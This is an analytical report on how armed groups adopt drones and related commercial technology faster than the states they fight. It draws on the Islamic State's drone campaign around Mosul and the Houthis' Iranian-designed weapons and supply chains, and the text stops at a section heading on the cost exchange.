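# When armed groups adopt commercial and AI technology faster than states

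## What it means for an armed group to out-adopt a state

Insurgents, terrorists and criminal organisations buy much of their technology in the same places as everyone else. Over the past two decades they have taken up camera drones, encrypted messaging apps and, lately, AI tools, and have sometimes learned to use them before the armies and police forces opposing them did. Researchers call such organisations violent non-state actors or non-state armed groups. In this report, "armed group" means any organised body outside the state that uses violence, whether its aims are political or commercial.

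States normally lead in new military technology because they have more money, more trained people and legal access to weapons markets. An inversion is a period when that lead reverses for one technology, so that an armed group uses it effectively and at scale while the state it fights neither matches nor counters that use. Adoption means making a technology part of an organisation's routine operations, which is much harder than buying it or trying it once. The adoption lag is the time from when one side uses a technology at scale to when the other side matches that use or has a working countermeasure.

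Most of the evidence concerns drones. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, an October 2026 study for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Allen concluded that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage. Such claims often conflate three things: adopting a technology first, using it at scale, and achieving an effect the state cannot counter.

### Being first, scale and effect

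Adopting a technology first gives an armed group little advantage by itself. In the dataset from *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), the earliest armed drone attack by an armed group was in 2006, when Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, launched three drones at Israel. Israeli F-16s intercepted all three, and the next recorded attack by any group came eight years later.

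An armed group can also use drones on a large scale without effect. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, carried out more drone attacks than any other group in Haugstvedt's data. In June 2021 they sent 17 drones against a Saudi military base, the most he recorded in a single attack, and the defenders reportedly destroyed all of them.

Effect is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what the other side could do in response. During the fight for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters flew small consumer drones over troops who had American air power behind them. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) cites a US infantry officer's complaint that jets and large military drones could do very little about a machine barely a cubic foot in volume. The coalition controlled the air at every height where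 its aircraft normally flew, but for a time it had no good way to stop drones in the lowest few thousand feet.

So an inversion can be narrow, and it is weak evidence of who is winning the war. In Myanmar, too, resistance groups built a drone force that outdid the army's for some years. But Newsday's report on the army's paramotor and gyrocopter attacks in January 2026 quoted an analyst who thought the military could still dominate the battlespace across the centre of the country. Worldwide, government forces took part in 74% of violent events in 2025, the highest share since global coverage began, according to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, a research group that logs political violence.

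An armed group can out-adopt a state without leading the world, because the comparison is only with the state it is fighting, which may have a poor army or a slow one. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho 2026) describes Ukraine and Russia as now using up drones at the rate of artillery shells, and no insurgency comes near that.

A state can end an inversion by either matching the group's technology or countering it. An army that builds its own drone units has matched the group even if it cannot shoot down any enemy drones. The inversion ends because the group no longer has something that the state lacks, although soldiers may keep dying from drone strikes at the same rate and the war may grow deadlier for everyone.

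### The equipment

Quadcopters, which are sold to hobbyists and photographers, are small drones with four rotors that take off vertically and hover. Agricultural drones, which farmers use to spray crops, work the same way but are larger and lift more. Fixed-wing drones fly like small aeroplanes, so they cannot hover, but they go further. According to NDTV, some of the Myanmar resistance's drones entered the country as ordinary commercial or agricultural machines.

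The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers using video from the drone's own camera and often flies it into the target. A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. An FPV drone can fit that description, but writers mostly use "one-way attack drone" for larger machines that travel much further. Better guidance and engines are making these larger drones resemble short-range missiles, according to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

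Jamming is the most common way to stop a small drone without shooting at it. A jammer disrupts the radio link between the drone and its pilot, or the drone's satellite navigation.

Quadcopters and crop sprayers are dual-use goods, civilian products that also have military uses. Once only states had drones, but now nearly anyone with a credit card can buy one (Paterson and Khalil, 2026, *The ungoverned sky*). In 2011 a Canadian manufacturer supplied Libya's rebels with surveillance drones that cost an estimated $100,000 to $150,000 each. Two years later a Phantom, the best-selling quadcopter of the Chinese company DJI, cost less than $2,000. The Phantom was less capable, but it could also carry a camera over a battlefield. Governments find such goods hard to control because an insurgent's purchase looks the same as a farmer's until someone modifies the machine.

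Cheap drones also shift the cost exchange, which is the price of an attack compared with the price of stopping it. If a defender fires a $200,000 missile at a $2,000 drone, it spends a hundred times as much as the attacker, even if the missile never misses. That ratio can mislead because a single shot should be judged against the value of what the drone would have destroyed, and a $200,000 missile that saves a warship is worth the money. The ratio becomes a problem when attacks continue for months and the defender uses missiles faster than factories can replace them. Jammers lower the cost of defense because, once an army has bought one, each additional drone it stops costs almost nothing.

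### The four-stage adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues proposed the adoption curve, a general pattern for how armed groups take up consumer technology. They derived it from two cases, drones and social media, and dated its stages for drones.

In early adoption, from 1994 to 2005, armed groups tried to use drones and mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to turn a remote-controlled helicopter into a weapon in 1994. The helicopter crashed, although the cult had perhaps $1.5 billion at its peak and had physicists and chemists among its members. In 2002, American supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, bought control equipment that failed at a fraction of its advertised range. Hezbollah did better, flying drones over Israel in 2004, but Iran had supplied both the aircraft and the training.

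In the iteration stage, from 2005 to 2014, manufacturers improved the product for their ordinary customers. Armed groups got those improvements without paying for the research, and meanwhile learned by practice. Progress was still slow. In 2011 US authorities arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft. The aircraft he had obtained could lift about an eighth of the load he was counting on. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list four barriers that held groups back until the end of this stage: short range, difficult controls, small payloads and high prices.

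The success rate rises sharply at the breakthrough stage, dated from 2014 to 2018. DJI had released the Phantom, which was ready to fly out of the box, in January 2013. An industry association estimates that world sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015. Organisation mattered as well as the ability to buy drones, and the Islamic State had a bureaucracy that could put them to use.

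Competition follows, as states, manufacturers and others build countermeasures and the two sides adapt to each other. By 2018 some 155 manufacturers were making counter-drone systems, according to a Bard College count cited in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020). Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear still thought that armed groups had the upper hand, but they left the outcome of this stage open, and it does vary. By July 2025 Myanmar's resistance was losing its lead because of jammers and supply problems, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025).

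In these terms, an inversion can begin at the breakthrough and lasts until competition produces an effective countermeasure. The social media case suggests why some countermeasures come sooner than others. Islamic State recruiters had great success on Twitter and Facebook around 2014. Twitter then suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for terrorist content between August 2015 and the end of 2017, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues judged that such measures had significantly disrupted the group online. A social media company can remove users because it still runs the service after they sign up, whereas a drone maker has far less control over a machine after selling it.

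The authors warn that the curve is a frequent pattern, not a law. Their evidence is also limited to two cases in which armed groups eventually succeeded, so it leaves out technologies that groups tried and dropped. In the drone case, different organisations went through different stages. Aum Shinrikyo failed in 1994, and the Islamic State broke through two decades later. The curve describes how a technology spread among many groups, which makes it a weak guide to how soon a particular group will become dangerous.

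A March 2025 analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, describes drone use as long stable periods interrupted by short bursts of change. It argues that state-backed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas caused the disruption by showing others what was possible. The two models agree on much of the history, but an intelligence service would watch state sponsors under this one and consumer products under the other. There is evidence for both. *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, by Chávez and Swed, finds that early adoption was limited to groups with higher capacity until commercial drones improved around 2013. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) likewise finds that factors inside a group and enablers outside it both shape adoption.

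### How many groups, how many attacks

In the newest worldwide count, from December 2025, ACLED identified 469 armed groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Armed groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year.

Older counts are far smaller. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (Clausen, 2024) puts the number of groups known to possess drones at more than 65. Daily Maverick's *Drones in Africa are a new frontier for armed groups* cites a count of 57 by Chávez and others, which covers propaganda and other non-violent uses as well as attacks. It seems odd that ACLED's count of groups that have attacked with drones is seven times Clausen's count of groups known to own them. Growth since 2020 explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from how each researcher defines a group, since ACLED includes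 militias and gangs, and a single civil war can involve many of them.

Counts of armed groups with drones can depend heavily on which drones are included. Chávez and Swed (2020) found three groups with military-grade drones, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all of which had Iranian support. Including commercial drones raised the count to 40.

The most careful long-run count of drone attacks by armed groups is Haugstvedt's, at 1,122 between 2006 and 2023. Some sources, such as International Policy Digest's *The New Arsenal of the Stateless*, give 1,107 for 2017 to 2023, and the difference may be the few attacks before 2017. The Houthis carried out 431 of the 1,122 and the Islamic State 257, together about three-fifths of the total. In 79% of the attacks, the group used a single drone.

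Haugstvedt worked from open sources and kept only incidents whose date, place and target he could verify, so his list is reliable but short. He has 22 attacks in Mexico, where officials report substantially more, and 27 in Myanmar. ACLED has recorded over 2,100 drone strike events by Myanmar's resistance groups since December 2021. Its count runs later than his, but the extra time does not explain a difference of that size. The choice of data also affects where attacks appear to be concentrated. Haugstvedt places 91.3% of them in the Middle East and North Africa, and *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar figure. In the same article, Horsey, a Myanmar specialist, calls Myanmar the most active drone theatre after Ukraine. The two statements can hardly both be true of the same years and data.

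Other databases leave out whole kinds of attack. GTTAC, a centre that compiles terrorism statistics, counts 810 drone attacks by non-state groups, but it includes only violence outside the rules of international humanitarian law, which excludes many insurgent attacks on soldiers in battle. UCDP (2022), the conflict data programme at Uppsala University, includes only events that its staff can link to a conflict already in its records.

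ACLED's own totals need the most explanation because journalists and researchers cite them so often. ACLED counts events rather than individual strikes, and its rules group all strikes on the same day, in the same place and between the same parties into one event (ACLED, 2026). Four strikes on one target in a day count once, while a strike on each of four towns counts four times. ACLED treats some cities as one location and divides others into neighbourhoods, so the same bombardment could count as one event in one city and five in another.

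A drone strike during a ground fight counts as a battle in the data. If defenders stop the drone before it does harm, the event counts as "disrupted weapons use". The "air/drone strike" category also includes strikes by ordinary aircraft, so separating out the drone strikes requires searching the notes attached to each event.

ACLED's counting rules make inversions harder to spot because they understate the activity that marks them. A group that goes from one strike a day on an army base to thirty still produces one event a day, and a group that learns to use drones in support of its infantry may seem to be using fewer of them. Official figures can also differ from ACLED's. The Guardian reported that ACLED recorded 149 drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 333. Both sources show a steep rise from the year before, and a trend within one source is usually more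 reliable than a comparison between two.

Attack counts are least useful for measuring effect. Haugstvedt found 494 deaths, under one per attack where the toll was available, and 200 of them came from two attacks in which the attackers also fired missiles. Casualties are also a poor measure for a weapon whose main use may be watching an enemy or draining its air defences. In his data, 50.8% of drones reached the target, defenders intercepted 37.3%, and the outcome for the rest is unknown. In his earlier 2020 study, the intercepted share was only 21%. The rise might mean that states were catching up, or it might reflect a change of targets, since many of the later attacks were aimed at Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Red Sea, where the defences were far better than the Iraqi army's in Mosul.

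## The Islamic State's drones in Iraq and Syria, 2015-2017

The Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate across large parts of Iraq and Syria. A propaganda video from that August was the first evidence that it flew DJI's Phantom drone, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016). At that point the group used the Phantom only for filming. It did not bomb people from the air on any scale for another two years, but captured documents show that it was already planning to.

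### From forms to bombing raids

Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi army unit, obtained 21 documents from a former Islamic State facility near Mosul University. An analysis she co-wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center (2017) dates them to about 2015. Most are equipment lists, purchase requests and receipts. Two are mission reports on a standard four-page form, which covered flight details, aircraft checks, the contents of the tool case and whether the mission succeeded. The pilot chose from six types of mission, including two types of attack, "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane". Both reports record training flights, in different provinces.

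The drone unit answered to a committee that ran weapons manufacturing. On 4 October 2015 a provincial governor asked this committee to give his aviation brigade whatever it needed. The documents are therefore good evidence that the group had an organised programme and meant to use it for attacks. They contain much less information about the aircraft that later mattered, because the lists include fixed-wing airframes but no quadcopters. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that the 21 documents are probably a tiny fraction of the programme's records.

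Islamic State drones first killed people in early October 2016. A small drone came down near a position of the peshmerga, the Kurdish forces of northern Iraq, and a bomb hidden inside it exploded while soldiers were examining it. Two peshmerga were killed and two French special forces soldiers were injured, according to Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS* (2017). The tactic depended on surprise, so it could not work often.

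Iraqi forces began their offensive to retake Mosul on 17 October 2016, with air support from a US-led coalition. Nine days later the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, said that Islamic State fighters were using drones to direct artillery and mortar fire (*ISIS Flying Drones to Spot Artillery Near Mosul*, 2016). Attacks by drones carrying explosives became frequent only from the end of December, according to UNAMI's *Report on the Protection of Civilians*, a UN account of the battle. On 24 January 2017 Islamic State released a video called "The Knights of the Dawawin", which shows its drones dropping small munitions on tanks, parked vehicles and crowds, often accurately. On the same day, Iraq's prime minister declared that eastern Mosul had been retaken.

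*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), the fullest study of the programme, places its peak in spring 2017, when the group was making between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. That range rests largely on images the group published. According to Vice's *The Islamic State Conducted Hundreds of Drone Strikes*, Nick Waters, a former British infantry officer, had collected over a hundred of these images from the first 20 days of February. The figures therefore fit February at least as well as spring. They also leave out failed attacks, which the group had no reason to publish.

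Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America think tank, similarly estimated over 300 drone missions in one month of the Mosul battle, about a third of them armed, according to Defense News' *How $650 drones are creating problems in Iraq and Syria* (2018). Counts over longer periods look low by comparison. Waters found a little over 200 attacks in the group's media in all of 2017, and Haugstvedt's verified list has 257 Islamic State attacks for all years. Either the peak lasted only two or three months or many attacks left no public record, and probably both.

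The most famous figure comes from General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command. In a May 2017 speech, reported by Larter (2017) in *SOCOM commander*, he described a day when 70 drones were in the air over 24 hours, 12 of them overhead at one point, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Thomas placed that day "five or six months ago", or November or December 2016, whereas Rassler dates it to early 2017. Rassler's date fits the other evidence better. In January a US official told Defense One that the coalition had seen about one enemy drone a day around Mosul over the previous two months. In February Iraqi troops counted 52 sorties on their busiest day, according to The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory*. Thomas may have been counting flights rather than separate drones, in which case one quadcopter could account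 for several of the 70.

The attacks continued after the fighting moved to Syria. In June 2017 a fighter near Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, told French journalists that drones bombed his side 15 or 16 times a day. In September US-backed forces in Iraq and Syria reported only seven drone sightings, according to *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017).

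That count leaves out the Syrian government's army, which was fighting the group separately. *Killer toys* (Waters, 2018) describes how the Islamic State used two small drones to destroy a large government ammunition depot in Deir az-Zour in October, when the programme was supposedly finished.

### How a besieged group did it

The aircraft were cheap. Pentagon officials said a typical quadcopter cost about $650, while Thomas gave a figure of $2,000. They came ready to fly, so the group only had to adapt them, arm them and train pilots. One specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could assemble the items on the purchase lists.

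Holding cities gave the group factories, machine tools and explosives. Late in 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, inspected the group's plants in Mosul. They found several sites making weapons to common specifications, with inspectors checking quality and managers reporting output to a central authority. This finding mainly concerned rockets and mortars, but Rassler infers from the drone forms that the group tried to run its drone programme the same way.

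Waters's footage suggests that production was less uniform than the paperwork implies. The group mass-produced standardised munitions in Mosul, a large industrial city, but seems to have relied on smaller workshops in Raqqa. Some of the munitions used outside Mosul looked poorly made. The central committee could set procedures and move money, but what each region built depended on its own supplies.

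The group also made drones part of how it already fought. It sent hundreds of suicide car bombs against Iraqi forces in Mosul, and the drivers could see little through their armour. Drone operators watched the streets from above and guided the drivers by radio or phone. In one video, a drone drops a munition on a group of soldiers. A military vehicle reverses, apparently to help the wounded, and a car bomb hits it seconds later.

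### The brothers' network

Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran the best-documented supply route through their IT and electronics businesses in Britain and Bangladesh. Five of their companies, headquartered in Wales, used versions of the name IBACS. Much of what Rassler knows about their purchases comes from the American prosecution of Mohamed Elshinawy, a Maryland man who had received more than $8,000 from the network for an attack in the United States.

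Between October 2014 and August 2015 Sujan used these companies and another firm to buy drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment. He often gave false Western-sounding names, and the network communicated through encrypted messaging apps. At least nine American and Canadian companies sold to him. Several shipments went to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State then held. On 24 March 2015 he ordered the same batch of drone parts twelve times from one company, for more than $16,000 in total. The transactions appear to have been legal, though Turkish authorities stopped one consignment of rocket test equipment and sent it back to the seller.

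A drone strike killed Sujan near Raqqa on 10 December 2015, and within days police had arrested associates in Britain and Bangladesh. The network survived through Sobuj, who had moved to Spain some months earlier and set up a new company there. Spanish police say the company used the same suppliers and contacts. Rassler thinks Sobuj's purchases then shifted from components towards complete drones. Spanish police arrested Sobuj on 22 September 2017. Police in Bangladesh detained 11 people the same day, and Danish police arrested a man the next day on suspicion of sending drones and infrared cameras to the Islamic State.

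The brothers were almost certainly not the only suppliers. Conflict Armament Research traced nine Islamic State quadcopters to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, none of which had sold to Sujan in 2014 and 2015. Buyers often purchased a drone in one country and activated it in another before fighters used it in Iraq or Syria. An Indian website sold one drone in August 2016, someone activated it in November, apparently in Britain, and investigators later recovered it in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar.

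Rassler's total of at least 16 companies in at least seven countries adds these seven sellers to Sujan's nine, and it combines two kinds of purchase. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that Sujan's early orders were probably for a project to counter American drones. The other seven sellers supplied the kind of quadcopter that the group armed.

The dates also help in judging how well the authorities disrupted supply. The bombing campaign peaked more than a year after the death of Sujan, the group's best-known buyer. Losing him may have slowed the group, but it did not prevent the campaign.

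### Tactical superiority and few deaths

In his May 2017 speech, Thomas said that the enemy had for a time "enjoyed tactical superiority in the airspace under our conventional air superiority" and that the only available response had been small arms fire. Rassler quotes the speech prominently but finds that the drones caused few deaths and that their impact was brief. He cites military officials who believed that drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people.

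That estimate looks too low. UNAMI lists four drone incidents in Mosul in February 2017, at a school, a mosque, a funeral and a residential street, which together killed 13 civilians and wounded 28. UNAMI describes its list as illustrative. Adding the two peshmerga brings the death toll to 15, before counting any Iraqi soldiers, who were the main target. A surgeon in the city estimated that month that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day injured in drone attacks.

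Even so, Rassler is right about the scale. At least 2,521 civilians died in the nine-month operation, according to *UN report concludes ISIL committed 'international crimes' during Mosul battle*. The 13 deaths on UNAMI's list are about half of one per cent of that total. A single car bomb on 6 November 2016 reportedly killed at least 35 civilians.

Thomas, however, was describing who could act freely in the lowest part of the sky, where the drones' effect came mostly from surveillance and from how soldiers reacted to hearing them. Waters writes that troops scattered at the sound. In 2017 he told Vice that reconnaissance was by far the greatest benefit drones gave the group. When a drone guided a car bomb to its target, the dead were recorded as car bomb victims, so deaths from drone bombs understate what the drones contributed by an unknown amount.

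Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage (2020), in *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda*, are more sceptical. They examined 524 drone-related images that the group released between October 2016 and December 2018. Just over half showed drone strikes, and another 160 showed other attacks, mainly suicide car bombings, filmed from above. They conclude that the drones had limited direct military value and that the group gained most from appearing to control the air like a state. This may be correct, but a study of propaganda images is bound to find propaganda value, and they acknowledge that they have no data on how the group used drones in combat.

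Iraqi forces finished retaking Mosul on 10 July 2017, which supports a coalition spokesman's statement to The National that drones were "not a game changer". The strike on the Deir az-Zour depot is the best counter-example, since it destroyed a large stock of a poorly funded army's ammunition. But few targets other than ammunition depots let a small bomb do so much damage.

The Islamic State gained a narrow lead over Iraqi forces in drone bombing around the end of 2016, when its attacks became frequent and Iraqi soldiers were mostly responding with rifles. By late April 2017 Iraqi units had copied the tactic, so by that measure the adoption lag was about four months. A reliable defence took longer. Thomas said in May that the threat was "not defeated yet", and reports from Raqqa a month later support his assessment.

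### Why the campaign collapsed

The decline came between June and September 2017, and several things that might explain it happened close together.

Jamming was available early, but there were too few systems and they covered too little area. In October 2016 the US Air Force disclosed that it had brought down a small drone near Mosul with an electronic warfare system 15 minutes after spotting it, according to Strategic Study India's *Extensive Islamic State Drone Use* (2016), a repost of a Bloomberg story. In January Singer told Defense One that a portable jamming gun was still not part of soldiers' regular kit, and he compared the Iraqis' rifle fire to celebrations at a wedding. The Pentagon put $700 million into a crash programme, and Thomas said new radio-frequency equipment reached the field quickly.

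UNAMI recorded fewer attacks by explosive-carrying drones in western Mosul, where the fighting began on 19 February, than in the east. Better jamming could explain the difference, but UNAMI gives no reason, and its list covers harm to civilians, not attacks on troops. Rassler points out that a fixed system protects only the place where it stands and that a portable one depends on the operator noticing the drone in time. He does not say how many drones jammers stopped.

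DJI took the unusual step of restricting its own drones in a war zone. It used software to create no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where its drones would refuse to fly or would warn the pilot. An engineer at a counter-drone company noticed the zones, and Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reported them in April. Timestamps he found show that DJI had added them between 24 and 27 February. Rassler dates the height of the bombing campaign to after DJI added the zones. They may have made flying harder, but they cannot have ended the campaign by themselves.

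DJI never claimed that the zones would stop the group's drones. Adam Lisberg, its North American spokesman, called the system advisory in Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* and acknowledged that people could defeat it. He would not say whether a government had asked for the zones. The zones also affected aid workers, journalists and friendly forces who flew the same drones. In late May DJI announced that it would cut the range and video of any drone whose owner had not activated it through the company. That date fits the decline better, but the group also flew homemade aircraft, and its buyers were already activating drones abroad.

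The coalition meanwhile bombed the programme itself. From 7 January it struck drones, launch sites or production facilities daily for at least several days, according to Defense One, but the number of drone attacks kept rising. The strikes seem to have been more effective in the summer, when US aircraft destroyed depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. Strikes on 12-14 September killed three more specialists near the Syrian town of Mayadin, according to CENTCOM's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017). One of them, Abu Salman, ran a research workshop in a nearby village, according to Long War Journal's *US-led coalition kills 3 Islamic State 'drone experts' in eastern Syria* (2017). US officials credited the air campaign with hobbling the programme. They were judging their own work, but the timing supports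 their claim.

The loss of territory probably explains more than any of these. Rassler calls control of cities and military sites a critical enabling factor, and Mosul had been the group's largest manufacturing centre. A small quadcopter has a range of only a few kilometres, so it is little use without a front line nearby. As the front shrank, sightings would have fallen even if the remaining pilots were as well equipped as before. The loss of territory may also help explain why bombing the workshops was more effective in summer than in January, since by then the group had fewer places to rebuild them.

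Some explanations can be ruled out more easily than the rest can be ranked. The brothers' network cannot explain the collapse, because Sujan died too early and police arrested Sobuj when the decline was almost complete. The February no-fly zones came too early to have been enough on their own. Jamming, strikes on workshops and the ground offensives all intensified during the same months, and the group did not keep its cities and factories on any front where it faced the new jammers. Ranking the loss of territory first is therefore a judgement about what the programme depended on. The October 2017 strike at Deir az-Zour gives that judgement some support. The Islamic State still had pilots who could carry out a damaging attack against an army outside the coalition, but it no longer had the cities that had let it attack every day.

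## The Houthis: commercial parts, Iranian designs and the Red Sea

The Houthis, who call their movement Ansar Allah, have kept their cities, unlike the Islamic State, whose drone campaign collapsed once it lost its own. They seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and still govern the north-west, where most Yemenis live, although a Saudi-led coalition went to war against them in 2015. They also have the support of a state, Iran, which supplies them with weapons. Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards have trained their fighters and sent advisers to Yemen.

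Iran's support makes the Houthi case hard to classify. The Houthis have frightened merchant ships away from the Red Sea, shot down American drones and, in 2026, struck the airport of the Saudi capital. But if Iran designed the weapons and shipped the parts, the Houthis were using another state's technology and had not necessarily adopted it faster than the states they attacked.

### The first drones

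In 2014 the Houthis' most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles, according to an early 2026 study of their supply lines by The Century Foundation, an American think tank. The Houthis captured some long-range missiles from the Yemeni army, probably used up the last of them by mid-2017, and then turned to Iranian designs.

The Houthis' drones came from Iran from the start. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020) dates their first use in combat to 2016, when the Houthis crashed unarmed drones into the coalition's American-made Patriot missile defense batteries to damage radars and other delicate equipment. Later drones carried explosives. The Qasef-1, a small one-way attack drone with a range of about 200 km, is almost identical to Iran's Ababil-T. In January 2019 a drone of this family exploded above a military parade at a Yemeni government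 base and reportedly killed six people.

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research examined eight Qasef-1 drones that Emirati troops had seized. Seven came off the same production line. Some had consecutive serial numbers, and some of their internal parts matched those in Iranian drones, so the investigators concluded that Iran had made them and supplied them in batches. The Houthis claimed in 2019 that they built their drones themselves. The eighth Qasef, captured in April 2018, gives that claim a little support. Its engine and most of its electronics were the same as in the others, but parts of its body were crudely moulded from fibreglass, and the investigators suspect the Houthis made them. The body is the largest part of a drone and presumably the hardest to smuggle.

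The Sammad, which appeared in mid-2018, had a larger warhead and an estimated range of 1,500 km, enough to reach cities deep inside Saudi Arabia. One captured that June had a civilian German engine with its serial number ground off. UN investigators recovered the number and traced the engine to a batch of 21 that the manufacturer had exported to a company in Athens in 2015. The batch then went to a company in Iran, in breach of German law. Knowing only that the engine was German would have suggested a very different supply chain.

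The Sammad's design is probably Iranian too, although the first two versions had not appeared in Iran's own arsenal. Iraqi militias later paraded them. The Century Foundation takes this as a sign that the Houthis sometimes test Iranian designs before Iran passes them to other groups.

### Who builds the weapons

In 2018 Houthi media began broadcasting tours of workshops where Yemenis made moulds for drones and assembled mortar shells. The items that authorities intercepted on the way to Yemen also changed. By 2020 about 35% of recorded seizures were components and raw materials, mainly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025 more than 80% of the items seized were for making weapons, rather than complete weapons.

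Researchers disagree about how independent of Iran this has made the Houthis. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* (Conflict Armament Research, May 2026) examines more than 800 missile and drone parts seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. The most important seizure was in June 2025, when the National Resistance Forces, a pro-government Yemeni armed faction, stopped a dhow, a traditional cargo boat, carrying about 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment. The Jerusalem Post reported that parts from the dhow belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile.

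The parts carried coded labels showing which missile each was for. AlTaher reported in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) that all the missile names were Iranian, not the names the Houthis use. Some of the electronics were less than two years old. This is strong evidence that someone in an Iranian-run system had sorted and packed these missiles for assembly in Yemen, and that the supply was current. It also weakens the idea, common by then, that the Houthis had become largely self-reliant.

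Yet only 5% of the 800 components were made in Iran. The rest came from 16 other countries and territories.

The Century Foundation's researchers interviewed about 150 people and compiled a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures on land and at sea. Of the items documented between 2021 and 2025, 35% came from China and 21% from Iran. They describe an arms industry inside Yemen that buys through traders in eastern China and front companies in the Horn of Africa, and hides its purchases among ordinary imports. In August 2025, security services in the government-controlled port of Aden seized a single shipment of 44 containers holding drones, drone parts and factory equipment such as computer-controlled lathes and machines for making circuit boards. The same month, they found a disassembled factory for short- and medium-range drones, declared as car parts, on a ship from China,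 according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Forces Are Importing Drone Parts and Supplies From China* (2025).

The two studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. An arms expert who compared the main Houthi weapons with Iran's for the Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for every major missile and aerial drone. The foundation's study also acknowledges that the Houthis cannot yet build highly complex weapons. They make the bodies, fuel and explosives for their missiles, but depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. Conflict Armament Research thinks the kits show that the Houthis know how to assemble such weapons. Both studies therefore describe Iranian designs, parts from all over the world and final assembly in Yemen. XCEPT, a conflict research programme, goes further in its summary of the Century Foundation study, saying it shows that the group "now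 manufactures many of its systems inside Yemen". The study is more cautious and often refers to assembly.

Conflict Armament Research and the Century Foundation differ mainly over who buys the foreign parts. A Chinese circuit board in a Houthi missile would carry the same label whether it came through an Iranian purchasing office or straight from a trader in China. Conflict Armament Research treats the foreign parts as evidence that Iran depends on foreign technology, while the Century Foundation treats China's large share as evidence that the Houthis have their own suppliers. Each conclusion fits the sample it is based on. Conflict Armament Research's 800 components came from seizures at sea, and the June 2025 cargo was the largest Iranian arms shipment to the Houthis documented up to then. The Century Foundation's database also covers container ports and roads, where commercial machinery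 is more likely to turn up. The Houthis probably use both routes, relying on Iran for missiles and more on their own purchases for simple drones.

Neither dataset contains much information on the most valuable parts. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but patrols have captured only five motors for them, all in one shipment in January 2024. The others came by routes that nobody was watching. The growing share of components may also reflect what inspectors have learned to look for. Two other kinds of evidence suggest that local production has grown. From about 2020, arms experts noticed that recovered missiles, drones and mines were more crudely built than earlier Iranian ones. Satellite images also show that night-time light at six suspected production or storage sites began climbing in 2020 and rose fastest between 2023 and 2025. The light is only evidence of activity,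 though, and a busy warehouse would look much the same as a busy factory.

### The attacks on shipping

The Houthis had already used this arsenal to bargain. Before the Gaza war, they had fired at least 1,000 rockets and missiles and carried out more than 350 drone attacks on rivals in Yemen and on neighbouring states. The Century Foundation credits the cross-border attacks with helping to push Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to seek a way out of the war in Yemen, which largely stopped with a truce in 2022.

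The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, after Israel launched its offensive in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October. They also fired missiles and drones at Israel, some from as far as 2,600 km away. Between October 2023 and October 2025 they carried out more than 115 complex attacks on commercial and naval vessels. Many shipping companies avoided the Red Sea, one of the world's main trade routes, and sent their vessels round the southern tip of Africa.

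This campaign combined weapons of different origins. The drones included the Sammad, which the Houthis assemble themselves. The cruise missiles included the Ghadir, an Iranian anti-ship weapon. The dhow stopped in June 2025 was carrying at least six of them. Either weapon could set a ship on fire, but their origins matter for deciding whether this was an inversion, because no armed group can order an anti-ship cruise missile from a commercial supplier.

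### Working out the cost exchange

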